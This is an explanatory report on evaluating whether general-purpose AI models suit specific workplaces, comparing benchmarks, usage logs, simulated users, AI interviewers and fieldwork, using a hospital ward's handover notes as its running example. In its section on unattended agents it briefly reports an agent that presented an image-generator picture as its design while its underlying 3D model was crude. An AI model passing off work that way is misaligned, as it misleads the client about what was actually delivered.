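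Grouping uses by task often fails this check. A handover note and a letter telling a patient what to do at home are both summaries of medical records, but a nurse starting a shift and a patient leaving hospital need different things. The handover note may have more in common with a rail controller's end-of-shift notes, because in both cases someone is taking over unfinished work and needs to see it first. Beyer and Holtzblatt's team similarly grouped an observation from a law office with one from a grocery shop.

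Even then, the same pass mark may not suit both settings, because staff in the rail control room may catch more omissions than staff on the ward. Deployers in a cluster can therefore share requirements but set their own pass marks.

### A list of typical uses

One response is to give evaluators a list of typical uses and the requirements of each. To judge such lists, Liao and Xiao borrow three criteria that Michel Beaudouin-Lafon, a researcher in human-computer interaction, proposed in 2004. A list has descriptive power if it covers a significant share of known uses, generative power if it helps people identify new ones, and evaluative power if it helps them assess a system for a particular use.

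The scenarios in HELM, the collection of benchmarks that Liao and Xiao welcomed with reservations, are an early attempt to classify uses by task, domain and language. One scenario is summarising news in English. The scheme has some generative power, because crossing the tasks with the domains and languages shows which combinations have no test. Its descriptive power is limited because the tasks came from language research.

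The main weakness of a label such as "summarisation, medicine, English" is that it fits both the handover note and the patient's letter, so an evaluator cannot use it to decide what to look for. Adding the reader and the reader's purpose to the label would help. Research on explaining AI models to people offers a precedent. Liao and Xiao report that Suresh and others (2021) drew on many studies of users to sort people's needs for explanations by what they know and what they are trying to do. Later work compared how important about a dozen qualities of an explanation were in different uses.

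The best objection to any list of uses is that people will keep finding new ones. At the technology company that Ye and Ranganathan studied, product managers and designers started writing code once they had AI tools, which a list based on their job titles would have left out. Providers can update a list, perhaps with the help of usage logs, but it will always be somewhat out of date.

An incomplete list still helps, because a deployer whose use is missing knows that it has more work to do. A misleading match is more dangerous, because a clinic might see "medical summaries" on the list and assume that the results apply to its letters. Each entry should therefore record who reads the output, what they do with it and why each requirement exists, so that the clinic can see how its own use differs.

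### Dimensions for every domain and dimensions for one

Another way to save work is to separate the qualities that matter everywhere from those that depend on the setting. Shrivastava (2025), in *DICE*, a position paper with Paula Akemi Aoyagui, proposes five dimensions for every domain:

- Faithfulness is whether the model follows the user's instructions without distorting information.
- Coherence is whether its outputs make sense, including whether they are logically consistent and relevant.
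- Robustness is whether its outputs stay the same when someone words a request differently.
- Epistemic honesty is whether it admits what it does not know, without becoming so hesitant that it is useless.
- Efficiency is what it costs in money and time.

Accuracy is left out because tasks such as brainstorming have no correct answer, and fairness is left out because its meaning varies too much between settings.

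The people in each domain then add their own dimensions. In one of the paper's examples, a psychiatrist wants a model to carry out preliminary assessments. A patient with schizophrenia might ask it how to remove a chip from their brain, so the psychiatrist checks whether the model discourages harm, whether it tends to agree with whatever the patient believes, and whether a human can interrupt the conversation. A high school that wants a model as a teaching assistant checks, among other things, whether it follows a teacher's marking scheme. If the scheme says to ignore grammar in a history answer, the model should ignore it.

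The common dimensions may share little more than a name from one domain to the next. Shrivastava suggests that a creative writer could measure robustness by comparing exact words, and might want a low score because variety is welcome. A health service could compare meanings and want a high score. A single robustness score from the provider would serve neither of them well. The dimensions carry over between domains mostly as a set of questions, much like the focus questions in Viller and Sommerville's Coherence method. These questions still have some value, because a psychiatrist thinking about harm may forget to ask about speed.

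A provider's figures are easiest to reuse when they measure efficiency. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model, at its highest effort setting, first of 74 for intelligence. The model took almost four minutes to begin an answer and averaged 44 minutes and $26.54 per task in the index. Despite its rank, it would be too slow for a nurse with a patient waiting, though a team that needs a report by tomorrow could accept the delay and cost.

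Shrivastava wants each deployer to weight the dimensions by importance, or rank them by priority, instead of taking a simple average. But a weighted average has the same weakness as the ward's general rubric, so the essential dimensions also need minimum scores. The psychiatrist and the school are illustrations. The paper reports no test of the method, though it describes plans to compare the method's rankings of models with those of human experts. It also doesn't explain how people should discover their dimensions. They could use contextual inquiry to do this.

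### Checking outputs at the moment of use

In *Contextual Evaluation of AI*, Doshi-Velez and Glassman doubt that anyone can establish in advance that a general-purpose model is fit for most of its uses. They propose that users check each output when they receive it, using tools that make checking quick and safe. They call this contextual evaluation, after contextual inquiry, and think it should replace benchmarks and staged user studies as the gold standard wherever personal context matters most.

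Their argument has two premises. The first is that there are too many possible inputs and outputs to cover. Nobody can describe every type of document that people may ask a model to summarise, so good results on a sample are weak evidence about the rest. The second is that whether an output is good depends on the user's goals at that moment. One doctor may want a summary of a patient's history to find chronic conditions, while another wants to know whether a new treatment could cause a bad reaction. A summary that suits the first doctor may leave out information the second needs.

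They conclude from these premises that advance tests can only flag problems. A model that does badly on a few patients' notes will probably do badly in use, but good results on those notes are weaker evidence that it will do well.

The size of the input range is a weaker reason for this than it seems. The ward's 300 notes were a tiny fraction of all possible notes, but they were enough to put an upper bound on the rate of omissions, because the rule of three does not depend on how many inputs are possible. It does require test cases that resemble future ones, which a ward can collect because it produces the same kind of note every day. A general assistant has no stable population of requests to sample from, since tomorrow's request may be unlike any of today's.

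Some uses also depend more than others on the individual user's goals. Nurses starting a shift want roughly the same thing from every note, and a fieldworker can find out what it is. Someone who asks for ideas for a public works budget may be a cyclist, a parent or a long-distance commuter, and may not know what they want until they see some suggestions. Doshi-Velez and Glassman accept this distinction, and say that with enough testing and redesign, a hospital department could come to trust a model's summaries of its clinical notes. Their argument is stronger for varied, personal requests than for repetitive work, which includes many of the uses organisations buy models for.

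### Omissions and agents that work unattended

Checking at the moment of use works well when the user can see the mistake. Doshi-Velez and Glassman cite spelling checkers as a precedent because they underline a doubtful word and leave the decision to the writer. A bad idea in a list is similarly easy to ignore.

Omissions are harder to notice. A nurse who does not know about a blood test cannot tell that a note leaves it out, however careful the reading. Doshi-Velez and Glassman devote much of their essay to this problem. They suggest showing users what a summary omitted, for example by grouping the omitted material by topic or displaying the rarest items. They also warn that both the summary and the list of omissions may reflect a model's confident but wrong judgement of what was important. For brainstorming, there is no source document to compare the output with.

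The ward can avoid the problem by having ordinary software copy pending tests into the note, but only after someone learns that pending tests matter. User checks therefore work best alongside requirements from earlier fieldwork, which can identify the omissions users are least likely to notice.

Agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with little supervision, create a different difficulty because there may be no user present while they work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are further copies of a model working on parts of the job. If 1,000 subagents each asked a person for one approval, and each approval took a minute, the person would need almost 17 hours.

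Checking only the finished product can also miss flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project in which AI agents had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a floor plan and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 made a good-looking picture with an image generator instead of basing it on its three-dimensional model, so a client who looked only at the picture would not have known that the model was crude and malformed.

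Another AI system could do the checking. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' work improved when a separate critic agent reviewed it and sent it back for revision. An AI was much less reliable as a final judge. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so at most about a third of the projects it accepted would have satisfied the humans. However, it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

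A more promising approach is to let an agent act freely when a person can easily undo what it does, and otherwise make it stop for approval. For example, it could search files without asking but wait for approval before sending an email it has drafted. Whether an action can be undone depends on the workplace. Moving a record to another folder may be harmless in one office but may remove it from a colleague's list of urgent cases in another. Someone has to learn this before the agent starts, so it is more necessary to set requirements in advance when the agent works unattended.

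### Dividing the work between providers and deployers

Providers and deployers could share the evaluation, since providers know the model and deployers know how it will be used. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) recommends running general evaluations as early as possible and publishing the results so that people downstream can judge whether the model suits their purpose. A news application and a creative writing tool could use the same test of factual errors, but the news application would need a stricter pass mark because its readers rely on the model for facts.

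The table applies this division to the ward.

| What the hospital needs to know | Who can best find out |
|---|---|
| How often the model leaves things out of long documents in general | The provider |
| How long answers take and what they cost | The provider, and then the hospital for its own notes |
| Whether and when the model will change | The provider |
| What nurses read first and which mistakes they already catch | The hospital |
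| How many omissions are tolerable | The hospital, with nurses and patients' representatives |
| Whether the finished system meets that limit | The hospital or the company that built the system for it |

The provider also publishes information about how it runs the service. Anthropic states that when its safeguards flag questions about biology and cybersecurity, less capable models will answer many of them, and that by default it keeps data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A hospital would want to know how often its notes set off the safeguards, since another model would then write them, and whether it may send patients' data under those retention terms.

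The EU's AI Act fits this division fairly well. It ties performance to an intended purpose but defines general-purpose models without one. Wang and colleagues describe the Act as giving providers of general-purpose models their own obligations and setting out separate responsibilities for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. Under Article 25, a deployer can legally become a provider by substantially modifying a system or changing its purpose. With a general-purpose model, changing the purpose can be as simple as typing a different request. If a hospital bought a system for writing letters and staff began using it for handover notes, nobody's evaluation would cover the new use.

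The main objection is that no party may be responsible for a fault. Between the provider and the deployer are companies that adapt models and build them into products. A software supplier might instruct the ward's model to keep its notes short, and the notes might then omit pending tests. The provider's evaluation of the model and the hospital's requirement would both have been correct, but the combination would have caused the fault. Wang and colleagues compare this with American product liability law, in which the supplier of a part is generally liable only if the part is defective or the supplier had a substantial role in fitting it into the product. That rule depends on a court being able to distinguish the part from the product, which is difficult once someone has retrained or adapted a model.

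Wang and colleagues would regulate models mainly by how they are used and what the consequences are, and would use technical measures such as model size only in narrow circumstances. They still want to hold providers responsible, since providers control the core of the system and many smaller companies depend on them. A sensible rule for evaluation would be that whoever makes the last change retests the finished system.

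Small deployers may be unable to do their share. A clinic with two doctors cannot spend two weeks on fieldwork, let alone collect 300 test cases for every use. A professional association could study one clinic in each cluster and publish the requirements and the reasons for them. Each member could then spend half a day checking whether the requirements apply. Members would need to report where the requirements did not fit, or the association would repeat its mistake in every clinic.

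### The case for general ability

All four approaches assume that fitness has to be judged separately for each use. The opposing view is that a sufficiently able model will do well at almost anything, so a good measure of general ability is enough. Liao and Xiao compare measuring a model's general ability to giving people intelligence tests, and object that models interact with people and affect them in ways fundamentally different from human intelligence.

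An employer does not list every task before hiring a clerk. It looks for general competence and expects the clerk to learn what the office needs, including things that nobody has written down. A model that could do the same would discover the requirements itself, by asking questions and noticing corrections, and much of the fieldwork would be unnecessary. Recent models have come much closer to this. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and answers "almost". He still sees important areas where the model falls well behind people, though no longer mainly because of simple errors. This standard also leaves out dealing with other people, as well as most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

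The best evidence for this view comes from broad samples of paid work, which are much closer to real uses than exam questions are. Two benchmarks built from such samples are OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
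| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of them public | 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, in 23 categories |
| Typical length for a human | About seven hours on average | 11.5 hours for the median project, 28.9 on average |
| Judgement | Experts in the occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without being told which is which | Three evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least equal to a professional's |
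| Best score in the original paper | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Not covered | Extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software, communication between people | Interaction with the client, teamwork |

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen very fast. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% by mid-2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic. Part of the rise came from giving agents better resources. For its mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a critic that reviewed its work. Deployers can provide much of this too, so they can also benefit from the improvement. Anyone who concluded from the 2.5% score that agents could not do freelance projects would have been badly wrong a year later.

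A score of 41.3% is good evidence that the model is worth trying for a deployer whose work resembles these projects, with a complete brief and a product that a client can inspect. It is also a reason to try the model before Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which scored about 21%.

### What the scores tell one deployer

In results from the same month, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, although both benchmarks consist of real professional work. GDPval has more documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has more design, video and architecture. A deployer who asked how good GPT-5 was at "real work" could have found either result.

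Scores for a single kind of work would be more useful, but the samples are small. The Remote Labor Index averages about ten projects per category. If a model completes four of ten, its true success rate in that category could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation. A model that passed all five could still have a failure rate as high as 45%, by the same calculation that gave the rule of three. The public set also touches only 208 (about 14%) of the 1,470 tasks listed in the US government's occupational database.

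A deployer also cannot assume that a model will handle short jobs well. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on projects that took people longer. The models tested could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but models finished some digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

The order of the models can change with the domain as well. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on an index of general capabilities but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The order can also change with the scoring method. On one benchmark of office work in Anthropic's results, Claude Fable 5.2 beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders used a list of criteria, but came slightly behind it when graders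 compared the models' outputs directly.

An average also doesn't show how severe the failures are. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to grade the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. Most often the model's work was acceptable but weaker, while about 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a false diagnosis. If a model lost half of its comparisons and 3% of those losses were catastrophic, 1.5% of all its outputs would be catastrophic. A hospital with a limit of 1% for such errors would have to reject that model, even though it equalled a professional on average.

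GDPval does offer deployers a useful formula for deciding whether a model saves time. A worker tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the job by hand if the result is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the time to review its output, w is the share of outputs that are good enough, and H is the time the job takes a person. For GPT-5, the average job took 404 minutes by hand and 109 minutes to review, the model took about 4.5 minutes, and 39% of outputs were good enough. The expected time is therefore about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. The model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R) ÷ H, which is 28% here. If reviewing takes half as long as doing the job, more than half of the outputs have to be good enough for the model to save time.

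This calculation estimates what it would take for users to check every output, as Doshi-Velez and Glassman propose. It assumes that reviewers recognise every bad output and, as Patwardhan and colleagues note, leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. A deployer can replace all four numbers with its own, but has to watch people at work to get realistic values for R and w.

The comparison with a new clerk also fails because a clerk has more ways to learn the context. GDPval tasks come with full instructions, whereas in most jobs part of the work is finding out what to do. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may do better. But a clerk spends weeks among colleagues and can ask about anything unfamiliar, such as the green sticker, which a model given only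 the text never sees. Employers also use trial periods, which are a kind of field test.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed criteria for each project in the Remote Labor Index and found them often insufficient. A design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards, so they asked evaluators to judge the work as a whole. The evaluators' verdicts agreed 94.4% of the time. Such agreement is easier to reach when most submissions are plainly inadequate, and Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work improves. Still, a deployer whose model meets every written criterion should also ask an experienced person whether they would accept the result.

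Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own work, which is the most direct alternative to relying on a general score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used the standard that the organisation applies to its staff. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a later round, none of six newer models met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of general capabilities. Eleven tasks at one organisation cannot show how the models would do elsewhere, but Epoch did not need to know that to decide whether to hand over its own work.

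## Whether usage logs, simulated users and AI interviewers can replace fieldwork

A provider that cannot spend 48 weeks on fieldwork has cheaper and much faster ways to learn about its users. It already holds usage logs, the records of people's conversations with its model. It can also have language models simulate users or interview real ones. But a deployer needs to know which requirements these methods would miss.

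### How providers sort conversations into uses

Providers receive far more conversations than anyone could read, and many contain private information. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic sorts them without people reading them. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups answers with similar embeddings into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and the system arranges the clusters from broad categories to narrow ones.

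To protect privacy, the system discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations. Another model then removes any remaining summaries that contain private information. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no private data in the final clusters, but this does not provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (2025) offers such a guarantee by building its summaries from keywords that several conversations share.

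The system sorted 100,000 conversations at a cost of about $49. It put 94% of almost 20,000 invented chats with known topics in the right category, but its figures for rare uses may be much less accurate. Suppose handover notes make up 0.5% of conversations, and the system puts 94% of them in the right cluster but also puts 1% of all other conversations there. Only about a third of that cluster would be handover notes.

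In its June report on how people use its Claude models, Anthropic (2026) sorted chats by what the model produced. Explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. Use has also become more varied. According to The Decoder, the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. A provider that studied only those ten would miss about four-fifths of the traffic.

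Logs can help a provider keep its list of typical uses up to date, including uses that nobody expected. But a category such as "documents and reports" would contain both a ward's handover note and a letter to a patient, which have different requirements. The provider could have the system identify who will read each document, but many users never mention this.

The results also depend on how researchers word their questions. In Anthropic's (2026) pilot, three outside research groups each used the system to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May. They saw only the final categories and percentages, so they could not check whether a badly worded question had put conversations in the wrong categories. They had first tested their questions on public chats, but those were more casual than the pilot's conversations, so some questions that worked on the public chats produced misleading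 categories in the pilot.

### What the logs leave out

If the ward's nurses used a chatbot for handover notes, its log would contain the record a nurse pasted in and the note the chatbot returned. It would not show the next nurse reading only the first five lines, or the senior nurse finding a missing test on the laboratory's list. At the technology company that Ye and Ranganathan studied, a log could show designers writing code but not engineers correcting it at someone's desk.

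Logs also show little of what happens to the output afterwards. A Stanford University group in Anthropic's pilot found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word, but the group could see only the conversations, and much editing happens elsewhere. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) measured Claude's success by asking Claude about the transcripts. This can miss mistakes that neither the user nor Claude noticed. In Bean and colleagues' medical study, people who failed to name a relevant condition may well have thought the chat had helped them.

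Outside data can make such estimates more trustworthy. METR, another group in the pilot, had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI. It compared those estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. This correlation is a reason to trust the estimates for coding, but not yet for nursing or law.

People who gave up on a tool are hard to find in its logs. A clerk who stops after three bad summaries may leave much the same record as one who needed only three. Linking logs to a survey does not necessarily help. For its June report, Anthropic linked about 9,700 survey respondents to their usage, but it excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions because their habits would be hard to measure. That makes sense in a study of regular users, but a deployer also needs to know why the others stopped.

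Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their analysis, and they counted information that could identify a 15-person business as private. A small clinic with unusual needs is therefore unlikely to appear in the published clusters.

A deployer can learn more from its own logs because it can connect them to the work. If the hospital keeps the model's draft and the note the nurse saved, it can see what nurses changed. If they often add pending tests, the model is leaving out tests it should include. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because the nurse may have found it correct or been too busy to check.

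### Language models in place of users

A developer could ask a language model to act as a nurse and list what she needs from a handover note. This takes minutes and needs no hospital permission. However, the model's answer comes from written material, and the most valuable findings of fieldwork are often things nobody has recorded.

*Context-aware LLMs for healthcare requirements engineering* (2026) compared requirements produced by language models with requirements that human experts had elicited. The study varied three things:

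- The model was GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Gemini 3 Pro.
- The background knowledge was none, material from a project proposal, or material from published literature.
- The role was none, a paediatrician or a geneticist.

The researchers ran each of the 27 resulting combinations 50 times, for 1,350 outputs. The number of requirements varied with the model and the background knowledge, but the requirements consistently matched the experts' poorly in meaning. Giving the models background material shortened their lists without improving the match, and telling them to act as a specialist made little difference.

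The 50 outputs from each combination were very similar, so a team that repeated the exercise might become more confident in the list without learning anything new. A poor match does not prove that the models were wrong, since they may have included sensible requirements that the experts overlooked. The paper concludes that language models may be useful for producing a first draft for people to work from, but not for imitating experts.

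*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to replacing human participants with AI. It reviews proposals to do so in psychology, user research and AI development. The proposals' aims included reducing costs and making the data more diverse. The paper argues that substitution conflicts with the values of representation, inclusion and understanding that are the reason for involving people at all.

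A nurse on the ward can say that she does not want the model, refuse to take part, or ask who will see her mistakes. A simulated nurse might produce the same words, but that would give nurses no influence over the decision, however good the simulation. This objection is weaker when researchers use simulation only to prepare for work with people, for example to rehearse an interview or remove obvious faults from a prototype before taking up nurses' time.

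Liao and Xiao advise basing evaluations that need few resources on studies of real people, and checking them against real use. The same advice applies to simulated users. For example, the hospital could instruct a simulated nurse to read only the first five lines of each note and report which medical tests are pending, and could run this on thousands of notes. It could write that instruction only because a fieldworker had already seen how nurses read the notes.

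### Language models as interviewers

A language model could also question real people. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using 101 website descriptions. Annotators shortened each description to a brief request, such as one for a site that searches for stocks and generates reports, and listed the details they had removed. The model had up to 20 turns to recover these details by questioning a simulated user, which revealed a detail only when a question was relevant to it.

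DeepSeek V3.2, the best of seven models, recovered 32% of the details. GPT-5.2 used almost all of its turns but recovered 13%. The models rarely found out what the site should look like.

Better instructions helped a great deal. In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave the AI interviewer a structured list of topics that website projects often involve, such as login and search, with details to ask about under each. The interviewer chose the most relevant topic at each turn and skipped those the user had ruled out.

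| How the model interviewed | Details recovered | Details about visual style recovered |
|---|---|---|
| It asked whatever it chose | 13% | Under 1% |
| It had to avoid a common interviewing mistake | 52% | 17% |
| It used the structured list | 69% | 55% |

Six students who played customers also gave the interviewer that had the list higher ratings than the alternatives. This is a large improvement, and it suggests that the first results depended as much on the instructions as on the models. The list resembles the focus questions in Viller and Sommerville's Coherence method, except that a language model compiled it from descriptions of other websites. It therefore helps an interviewer remember what such projects usually need.

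However, every missing detail in this test came from a written description, and the simulated user could state it when asked. Real people often can't state the details of their own work, as with the secretary Beyer and Holtzblatt describe, who checks her chair for messages from her boss. An interviewer could recover every detail in the test and still never learn about a habit like hers.

*Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) compared interview questions written by GPT-4o with questions written or asked by people. The researchers collected 14 interviews about how people find an apartment, a restaurant, a hiking trail or a clinic, and had GPT-4o write follow-up questions. Raters scored 20 of these for relevance, clarity and informativeness, and found them no worse than the human interviewers' questions. In another experiment, GPT-4o and a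 human analyst each had to write a question that avoided a particular common mistake, such as failing to draw out tacit knowledge. Raters thought GPT-4o did this better in 87 of 128 pairs (68%).

The raters only read the questions, so the study does not show whether GPT-4o's questions would have uncovered more requirements. GPT-4o also worked only from what people said. An interviewer had to see the page designer draw a box around a line of text to ask him why he drew it. Shen and colleagues present their method as help for human interviewers, and a fieldworker watching, listening and taking notes at once might welcome a suggested question.

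### Requirements that people imply but do not state

Language models can also search existing interviews for needs that nobody stated directly. Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, tried this at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a description of the company's software and the transcripts of 12 interviews, each about an hour long. In one interview, staff discussed how team leaders assess analysts. The model inferred that software could transcribe and check the recorded calls that team leaders were checking by ear.

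With the best settings, the model found every requirement that people had stated, but 27% of the items it listed were not stated requirements. Two-thirds of the errors the researchers examined came from treating a mention of manual work as a request to automate it.

The model also inferred 104 unstated requirements. Two experts at the company judged, on average, that 75% of them would save time, though the experts agreed only moderately with each other. Their most common complaint was a lack of technical detail, and some suggestions were beyond what the company's tools could do. Nobody built the suggested software to check whether it would save time.

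This method looks only for things to automate, which is a bigger problem for judging fitness. Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as an opportunity to introduce software, and their template for justifying one begins with "Automating". If a London controller had complained that sorting flight strips took time, this method would probably have recommended automatic sorting, which the fieldwork there ruled out. Similarly, a team leader who listens to calls may learn things about an analyst that an automatic check would miss.

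A team could tell the model to look for manual steps worth keeping, but the model could find them only if the transcript contained some sign of their value. The method links each requirement to the passage that suggested it, so a researcher can go back to the speaker, ask to see the work, and find out whether the manual step has a purpose.

### Interviews with thousands of people

AI interviewers can speak to far more people than human researchers can. Anthropic (2025) built one because its logs did not show what people did with Claude's outputs or how they felt about them. In the first trial, the interviewer spoke to 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. *What 81,000 people want from AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports on AI-led interviews with 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages.

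The AI interviewer asks a fixed set of questions and adapts its follow-up questions to the answers. This can reveal the purpose behind a request, as a contextual inquiry does. For example, some people first said they wanted to automate their emails. When the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families.

People may also tell an AI interviewer about things they hide at work. In the first trial, 69% of the general sample mentioned the social stigma of using AI, and a fact-checker said, "I don't tell anyone my process." A fieldworker in that office might never have seen the fact-checker use AI. But people knew they were talking to an AI about AI, which Anthropic acknowledges could have affected their answers.

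The interviews and the logs differed on how people work with AI. In the interviews, 65% of professionals said AI mainly helped them do a task, while 35% said it mainly did the task for them. In Anthropic's analysis of conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The samples were different, which may account for some of the gap. People may also revise the output after the chat or overstate their own part in the work. Watching some of the same people at work would help researchers decide between these explanations, which they can't do from either source alone.

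In an interview, a microbiologist described work with a bacterial strain in which each step had to begin when the cells reached a certain colour. The differences in colour "have to be seen to be understood", and people seldom write them down. A developer building an AI system for that laboratory could learn from the interview what to look at on a visit, but not how to recognise the colours.

A large sample also does not make up for missing groups. The 80,508 people were active Claude users who accepted an invitation, so the study provides little evidence about people who had stopped using Claude. Anthropic does not offer the interviewer in its business products, so a nurse who used Claude only through her hospital's system would not have received an invitation.

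### Comparing the cheaper sources with observation

None of these studies compared its results with what an observer found in the same workplace. The healthcare study used experts' requirements as its standard, *REQELICITGYM* used written descriptions, and Sivakumar and colleagues used the opinions of two experts. These standards may leave out the same tacit knowledge as the methods, so a good score would not show that a method could replace fieldwork.

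A deployer could make the comparison on a small scale. Suppose an AI interviewer questions the nurses on a ward and finds 20 requirements. An observer who has not seen the results finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The interviewer has found two-thirds of what the observer found. Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many animals live in an area:

estimated total = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

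The two lists together contain 25 different requirements, so about five remain undiscovered. The formula assumes that requirements found by one method are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. But requirements that are easy to describe are often easy to see, so more than five probably remain undiscovered. The hospital should also look at which requirements the interviewer missed. If one of them is that pending tests must be at the top of the note, finding two-thirds of the requirements is not good enough.

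Recordings of screens and meetings could capture some of what a fieldworker would see. Suchman learned a lot about the photocopier from video, and a screen recording would have shown the page designer drawing his box and deleting it. A language model could search weeks of such recordings for repeated steps, which no observer has time to do. But a screen recording would not have shown the green sticker on a problem report, and a meeting recording would not show how controllers handle flight strips.

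Recordings also seldom show why someone did something. An AI interviewer could show the page designer the clip the same afternoon and ask about his box, as Beyer and Holtzblatt do with recent events. For work done mostly on a screen, recording people and then interviewing them this way might come close to a contextual inquiry. It would be a much poorer substitute on a ward, where nurses move around, talk to patients and read paper notes.

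The other obstacle is consent, which was also one reason the chatbot team didn't record real teaching consultations. Screen recordings capture private messages and could let managers monitor individuals, so people may refuse them or work differently while being recorded. An observer can stop taking notes and leave the room when asked.

### When a deployer can rely on a cheaper source

The right source depends on what the deployer wants to know. The table suggests where each source might be enough and what should make the deployer visit the workplace anyway.

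| What the deployer wants to know | Cheaper source | Reason to visit anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Which jobs staff give to a chatbot | Its own usage logs | Staff may be using private accounts |
| What users like, dislike and hope for | AI interviews | People who stopped using the tool do not take part |
| Which common topics a list of requirements has missed | A language model with a structured list | The workplace differs from those behind the list |
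| Whether outputs meet a known requirement | Simulated users | Nobody has compared them with real users |
| Which manual steps and informal checks the tool must not remove | None of these alone | Staff may not think of them as worth mentioning |

Replacing fieldwork with usage logs, simulated users or AI interviewers is most reasonable when someone has already done fieldwork on a similar use and the reasons behind its requirements still apply. The deployer then looks for differences from a known case, which an interviewer can ask about directly. It also helps if most of the work happens on a screen, because logs then record more of it.

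The need for fieldwork also depends on the consequences of missing a requirement. If a company uses a model to draft its staff newsletter, an editor can correct most mistakes before anyone else reads it, so logs and a few AI interviews are probably enough. If a hospital uses a model for handover notes, a missed requirement could harm a patient before anyone notices, so someone should watch nurses at work first.

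For cases in between, a deployer could start with logs, simulated users or AI interviewers, then spend half a day with each of two or three people, including one who has stopped using the tool. If the deployer finds nothing important missing from the list, there is some reason to rely on the list, although so few visits can easily miss something. If the deployer finds even one requirement that would have changed the decision, they should do more fieldwork before choosing a model.
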